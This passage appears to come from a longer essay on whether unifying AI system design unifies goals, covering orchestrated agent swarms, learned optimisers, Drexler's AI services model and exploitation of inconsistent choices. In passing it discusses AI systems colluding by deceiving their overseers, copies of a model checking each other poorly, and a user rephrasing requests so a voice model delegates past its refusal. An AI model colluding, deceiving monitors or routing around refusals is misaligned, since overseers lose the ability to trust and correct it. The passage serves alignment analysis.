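Many groups of agents mix models from different companies, so no single builder can train all the parts. *SwarmResearch* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an orchestrator chooses which earlier solution each new coding agent should try to improve. In one experiment, the researchers used MiniMax's M2.5 for the subagents and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the orchestrator, because M2.5 struggled in that role. With the same number of attempts, the mixed system beat the best fixed arrangement of M2.5 agents on four of five tasks. Nobody had trained the two models to work together, and the researchers did not have the access to Claude's weights that they would have needed to do so.

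Moonshot has also previewed "Claw Groups", which mix agents from several suppliers. Zhang reports that it introduced them with K2.6, K2.5's successor, which can run up to 300 subagents. So the company that has published the most about training an orchestrator is also preparing for groups it could not train as a whole.

Separate ownership is less of an obstacle to reinforcement learning than to ordinary joint training. A builder can train its own agent around a rented model by treating that model's replies as part of the environment, as Moonshot did with its frozen subagents. Cognition plans something similar for its "smart friend" pattern, training its own models to consult a stronger adviser. If the adviser comes from another company, the builder can train only its own model, which may no longer work as well with the adviser after the supplier replaces it.

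Builders who cannot change a model's weights can still change its instructions. Gao and colleagues extracted lessons from earlier runs, including notes on what each subagent model was good at, and gave them to the orchestrator as text. This improved results on several tasks without training, and a builder can rewrite the notes whenever a supplier changes a model.

### Comparison with driving

Like the jointly trained modules of Waymo and UniAD, agents in a group have different jobs and a common measure of success. K2.5 fits only half of that pattern, because Moonshot used the score to train the orchestrator but not the subagents. This is closer to the first stage of UniAD's training, when only some of its modules learned, but Moonshot never went on to train the orchestrator and subagents jointly. Xu's bidding agents fit the whole pattern, but only at small scale.

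Driving companies also own all their modules and use the same few for every journey. K2.5's orchestrator creates a new set of subagents for each task, so training cannot adapt each part to a fixed set of others, as it can with a car's perception and planning modules. To train both the orchestrator and the subagents, a builder would have to make subagents useful to an orchestrator in almost any role.

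For premise 3, this is evidence that builders feel pressure to train agent systems towards a common result, at least when they control an important part of the system and can score the outcome. It is weaker evidence that this pressure leads them to merge the agents, because Moonshot had already trained a single research agent end to end in 2025 and next trained a model to run a group of agents.

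## Does unifying a system's design unify its goals?

Xu's three Minecraft agents learned from one shared reward, but each kept its own weights and its own job. It is unclear whether such a group has one goal, three goals or none. According to premise 4 of the argument from history, a system with a unified design has more unified goals. The engineering record can't test this directly, so it helps to define a goal more carefully and then look for systems that have a unified design without unified goals, or the reverse.

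### Loss, objective and goal

A *designer's objective* is what the builders want from a system, such as a car that takes people home safely. The *training loss* is the formula they use to adjust its weights, such as the distance between the car's planned path and a human driver's. A *system's own goal* is a standard it uses while running to choose between possible actions. Every trained system has a designer's objective and a training loss, but it may have no goal of its own.

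Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave a strict test for such a goal. They call a system an *optimiser* if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Image classifiers usually aren't optimisers either. Training reduced their errors, but the finished network computes an answer without searching.

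Even when training produces an optimiser, its goal can differ from the one in the loss or reward. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score. The difference appears only when the agent meets a blue door and a red object that isn't a door. An agent that always heads for red objects still has a unified goal, so this example alone does not count against premise 4. But an agent that heads for doors in large mazes and red things in small ones would score just as well in training, and it has no single goal.

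Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes a similar point about reinforcement learning. Suppose a person rewards an agent for putting trash in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever tendencies led to it, such as grabbing objects that look like trash. Turner expects the agent to end up pursuing something that accompanied reward, such as getting the trash put away, more than reward itself. In the reinforcement learning formula given earlier, the score *r* only sets the size and direction of a change to the weights, and nothing in the formula requires the model to represent *r*.

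Turner argues that selecting agents for high scores need not produce agents that pursue high scores, just as evolution selected for passing on genes without producing animals that make this their aim. *Two notions of a goal* adds that learning and acting separate once training ends, because a deployed agent still chooses actions but no longer learns from the results.

Turner later limited the claim to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust an agent's tendencies directly without building a model of the world. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, Gwern Branwen objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A plausible example is a program that predicts the reward from each plan and picks the plan with the highest. So whether the training score becomes the goal depends partly on how a system chooses its actions,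 and an observer can't tell that from the number of its parts.

Judging goals by behaviour alone is also a problem. Hubinger and colleagues point out that one can always invent an objective that assigns 1 to whatever a system does and 0 to anything else, and by that standard even a bottle cap has a goal. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, notes that a system that acts only once cannot show inconsistent preferences. Attributing a unified goal to a system is therefore informative only if the goal is much simpler than a list of the system's actions and predicts what the system will do in new situations.

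### Why varied work may matter more than joint training

Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why some systems might develop an internal search and others might not. It measures optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Training has *P* bits to spend on a system that faces *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Training can spend the bits on fixed habits, which it has to divide among the *N* situations. It can also spend *f(x)* bits on building a search procedure that contributes *x* bits in whatever situation arises. Each situation then gets

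(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and f(x) = 20x, so *x* can be at most 50. With 10 kinds of situation, habits alone give each kind 100 bits, while using all of *P* for search gives 50. With 100 kinds, habits alone give each kind only 10 bits, while search still gives 50.

On this model, varied work makes a system more likely to develop goals of its own, while joint training by itself makes little difference. A speech recogniser still does one narrow job after builders combine its steps, whereas a general-purpose agent constantly meets new problems. General language models would therefore be more likely than translation networks to develop goals. For the same reason, Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training many narrow AI services, as Drexler proposed, might make internal optimisers less likely.

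They call this a toy model. They also assume that a system with an internal search will have a coherent objective, though they admit it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one.

### Where design and goals come apart

A speech recogniser trained end to end has one loss for all its weights but no evident goal. It transcribes a sentence and stops. Drexler similarly describes Google's neural translator as having no goal beyond translating the sentence it has received.

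By the strict test, the classical recogniser comes closer to having a goal. Its decoder searches possible sentences for the one with the highest p(X|W) × p(W). Engineers wrote this objective into the program, and it determines the whole system's output. A CTC network that outputs the most probable symbol for each frame does no search. Replacing the classical recogniser with that network would unify the design but remove the explicit objective. Many end-to-end recognisers keep a search step, however, so the contrast is often smaller in practice.

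A classical driving planner is a clearer counterexample, because its choices affect the world. Suppose the planner chooses the plan with the lowest cost, where

cost = seconds of delay + 10 million × probability of a crash.

Suppose a self-driving car is behind a stopped delivery van, and its formula for choosing actions counts a one-in-a-million crash risk as 10 seconds of delay. Waiting would take 20 seconds. Overtaking would take 3 seconds and carry a one-in-a-million crash risk, for a total of 13 seconds, so the car overtakes. If a bend in the road doubles the risk, the total for overtaking rises to 23 seconds and the car waits. Engineers trained the perception and prediction modules separately, but every action depends on this one formula, which trades time against safety at a fixed rate.

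A single network that imitates thousands of drivers may have no such fixed rate. If people take more risks to save time on the way to work than in a car park, the network may copy both habits. Its design would then be more unified than the classical planner's, but its goals would be less so. Tesla's complaint that human values are hard to codify was in effect about writing formulas like this one.

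Copies of one model have the same training but can receive conflicting instructions. An orchestrator might tell one copy to draft a contract for a landlord and another to find every clause that harms the tenant. The copies still have the same tendencies in matters the instructions don't cover, such as when to refuse a request. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) criticises Drexler's report for neglecting foundation models, which are general-purpose networks that builders adapt to many tasks. A company can now build dozens of narrow services on one broadly trained network, so dividing a system into services, as Drexler proposed, no longer means that each part has had narrow training.

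Drexler also lists conditions that make it easier for AI systems to collude, for instance by giving people deceptive answers. These include a small number of systems and similarity between them, such as shared histories and objectives. He thinks collusion would be harder for diverse systems with different information and opposing roles. By this reasoning, copies of one model could be worse at checking one another than the same number of models from different companies. Separately run agents might also coordinate without their builder intending it. Drexler thought that unintended interactions of some kind would probably be routine among AI services.

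Builders sometimes keep a part separate because it should not share the aim of the part it checks, as with Waymo's validation layer or Cognition's clean-context reviewer. One might expect a system with a veto to have a single combined aim, such as making as much progress as possible within a limit on risk. Whether it does depends on the interface. Consider an invented car with three possible plans:

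| Plan | Progress in the next ten seconds | Crash risk |
|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 100 metres | 5 in a million |
| Follow slowly | 50 metres | 1 in a million |
| Stop | 0 metres | Almost none |

The driving network proposes the plan with the most progress, and the checker blocks any plan with a risk above two in a million. If the checker blocks a plan, the car stops. With all three plans available, the network proposes overtaking, the checker blocks it, and so the car stops. If a lorry makes overtaking impossible, the network proposes following slowly, the checker allows it, and so the car moves.

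The car therefore stops when it could either overtake or follow slowly, but follows slowly when it can't overtake. No fixed ranking of overtaking, following slowly and stopping explains both choices. If the network instead sent the checker a ranked list of plans, the checker could cross out overtaking and the car would follow slowly in both cases. The network and the checker would be just as separate, but one consistent set of aims would explain the car's behavior.

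### Which kinds of unification predict a unified goal

A learned interface is weak evidence of shared goals, because it concerns only how the parts communicate. Joint training is better evidence, because on familiar inputs each part tends to do what improves the final score. But engineers can train parts together as opponents. Drexler mentions generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images, another is trained to tell them from real ones, and each scores worse as the other improves. Running everything on one network gives the parts common tendencies and blind spots, but they may still work against each other when given different instructions.

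How a system makes its final choices is a better predictor of whether its aims are consistent. They are likely to be consistent if one part compares all the options by one standard and keeps a record of earlier decisions. The classical driving planner comes close to this despite its many modules. So can a single-threaded agent, or an orchestrator that alone decides what to do with its subagents' reports. The record may also matter because, according to Hubinger and colleagues, a system that can store and recall information can more easily learn to carry out a complex search.

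Premise 4 is therefore too broad. Unifying a system makes a unified goal more likely if it puts all the final choices in one place or gives one network a wide range of work. Joint training alone is much weaker evidence of a unified goal, and replacing an explicit cost formula with imitation could even make the system's goals less consistent.

### The dispute over AI services

Drexler wrote his report to challenge the assumption that advanced AI would be a single rational agent, or that any group of capable AI systems would amount to one. He argued that there is no standard way to add up the preferences of separate agents, and that rational agents can end up with an outcome worse for all of them than another they could have reached. A user can also consult one agent and then its competitor, which is impossible with a single agent. He counted conflict between a system that proposes actions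 and one that criticises them among the design's "features, not bugs".

Drexler accepted that end-to-end training was powerful and expected builders to use it for components. He doubted that anyone would train one undifferentiated system to hold conversations, drive cars and do AI research, because it was unclear what inputs, outputs and objective would suit all of them. He also thought a component trained for one job would miss things that are common elsewhere. For example, children rarely chase balls into the road but often chase them in playgrounds, so a driving system could benefit from a separate model of how people behave.

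That forecast has proved partly right. One of Drexler's examples of a naturally structured system was a voice interface with separate parts for recognising and interpreting speech, a division that GPT-4o later removed. A single training objective, predicting the next word, also turned out to be able to teach one network conversation, translation and programming. But builders have connected those networks to search tools, reviewers and subagents, much as he expected.

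Drexler's case for safety depends more on limiting the task than on dividing the system. A translation system whose task ends when it finishes a sentence would gain nothing by acquiring money or preventing people from switching it off, even if one network replaced all its modules. Supporters can add that training usually scores results over a limited period, so connecting several bounded services may be easier than training one system to plan over years. The best reply is that customers want agents to take on longer, less clearly defined jobs, which weakens the limits in modular and unified systems alike.

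In *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), Drexler called his approach "additive rather than subtractive" and wrote that dangerous superintelligent agents could still emerge fairly easily, perhaps unavoidably. His open-agency proposal, also from 2023, assigns generating, criticising and carrying out plans to different AI systems, while people choose which plans to accept. Builders who adopted it would keep the design divided partly to prevent its goals from becoming unified.

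Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is about a different kind of integration, between deciding and acting. If a person's approval takes half the time of each decision on a stock exchange, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed, so competitors will want to remove the person. Branwen adds that acting helps a system learn, because it can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiments to run. An agent can also decline to act, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best adviser.

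A person who approves each action applies standards that the program may lack. If builders remove that person, the program's own standards determine what it does, so greater autonomy can affect a system's goals even if the number of its parts stays the same. Speed is a much weaker reason to remove an automated checker than to remove a person. If the checker takes up 1% of the time, removing it makes the system only about 1% faster.

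The best reply to Branwen is that useful actions need not serve a wide-ranging goal. Choosing which image to train on next is an action in Branwen's sense, and a program can do it well without having a goal beyond the images. Branwen could answer that customers want outcomes, such as money from trading, more than advice. Such outcomes may require many kinds of action over a long period, and then some part of the system has to keep the rest working towards them.

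In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo (2019) agreed with Drexler that AI services would surpass people in many ways before any single AI did so in general. But he thought Drexler had probably underestimated how far the services would converge into something like a single goal-directed agent. He also thought the services model might describe early AI development better than the period when AI becomes truly dangerous.

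Ngo's prediction that learned interfaces would outcompete hand-specified ones only weakly supports this claim about goals, since a learned interface can connect parts with opposing aims. Orchestration supports it better, because a company that uses a hundred AI services has to make them serve one plan, and an AI system that takes over that job will make many of the final choices. Drexler agrees that a combination of services could behave like a unitary agent, so he and Ngo differ mainly over how strongly builders will be drawn to such combinations. The orchestrators sold by Anthropic and Moonshot are some evidence for Ngo's view, although each one usually coordinates work on a single user's request and has no lasting plan of its own.

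### Exploitation and performance selection

Competition could make a system's goals more unified through *exploitation*, in which a rival profits from the system's inconsistent choices, or through *performance selection*, in which customers prefer the product that works better.

As an example of exploitation, suppose a company's purchasing system has three modules that vote on which of three contracts to hold. Each module ranks the contracts consistently.

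| Module | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A | B | C |
| Price | B | C | A |
| Reliability | C | A | B |

Two of the three modules rank contract A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A, so the system's preferences under majority vote are circular. Suppose it starts with contract C and will pay £1,000 for any switch that wins the vote.

1. A broker offers B in exchange for C and £1,000, and the system accepts.
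2. The broker offers A in exchange for B and £1,000, and the system accepts.
3. The broker offers C in exchange for A and £1,000, and the system accepts.

The system has contract C again and is £3,000 poorer. The broker can repeat the process until the money runs out or somebody notices.

The company could stop this exploitation by refusing to buy back a contract it has given up, or by letting the price module decide alone. Neither change requires joint training or fewer modules. Exploitation gives builders a reason to make a system's choices consistent, but not necessarily to change the rest of the design.

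The engineering record shows that unified systems were selected for performance. Google's end-to-end recogniser made fewer errors than its production system, and Kuaishou's unified recommender cost less to run than the old cascade. None of the builders discussed so far reported unifying a system because rivals were exploiting conflicts between its parts. The closest case is Go, where a program that plays against itself has its weaknesses exploited. But the rules fixed the program's aim in advance, and its opponent exploited bad moves rather than inconsistent preferences. Commercial incentives also appear to be driving the move towards agents. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, companies are making AI more agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it.

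Selecting for performance can still make a system's aims more consistent. Suppose one car overtakes only on straight roads and another only on bends, and each meets a slow vehicle a million times on each kind of road. Overtaking on a straight road saves 30 seconds and adds a crash risk of one in a million, while overtaking on a bend saves 10 seconds and adds a risk of five in a million. The first car saves 30 million seconds and has about one extra crash, while the second saves 10 million seconds and has about five. A company that measured delays and crashes would choose the first car, which makes the more sensible trade-off, even though no rival had exploited the second.

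This pressure covers only the situations the company tests and the outcomes it measures. It also applies to pipelines, whose engineers can correct a planner's cost function without retraining the perception system.

Customers may prefer a product without strong aims of its own. A law firm might ask a language model to argue for the claimant in the morning and the defendant in the afternoon. Describing the model as always aiming to follow instructions predicts little about its behaviour until someone supplies them.

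Evidence of exploitation would most likely come from trading, bidding, negotiation and computer security, where opponents can test a system repeatedly. The system would keep losing when an opponent presented the same options in a different order or took them to a different module. These losses would continue even if each module became more skilled, but would stop if the modules' choices were made consistent. In a system like GPT-Live, a user might find that the voice model refuses a request that the model behind it accepts, and learn to phrase the request so that the voice model delegates it. OpenAI could fix this without merging the models by giving both the same safety training.

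A controlled test could set the same adversary against two bidding systems with equally accurate forecasts, one whose modules vote and one with a single ranking. If the voting system lost more money, that would show inconsistency can be costly. But the result would support the argument from history only if builders also responded to such losses by merging the modules or training them jointly, and a simple rule against repeated trades might be enough.
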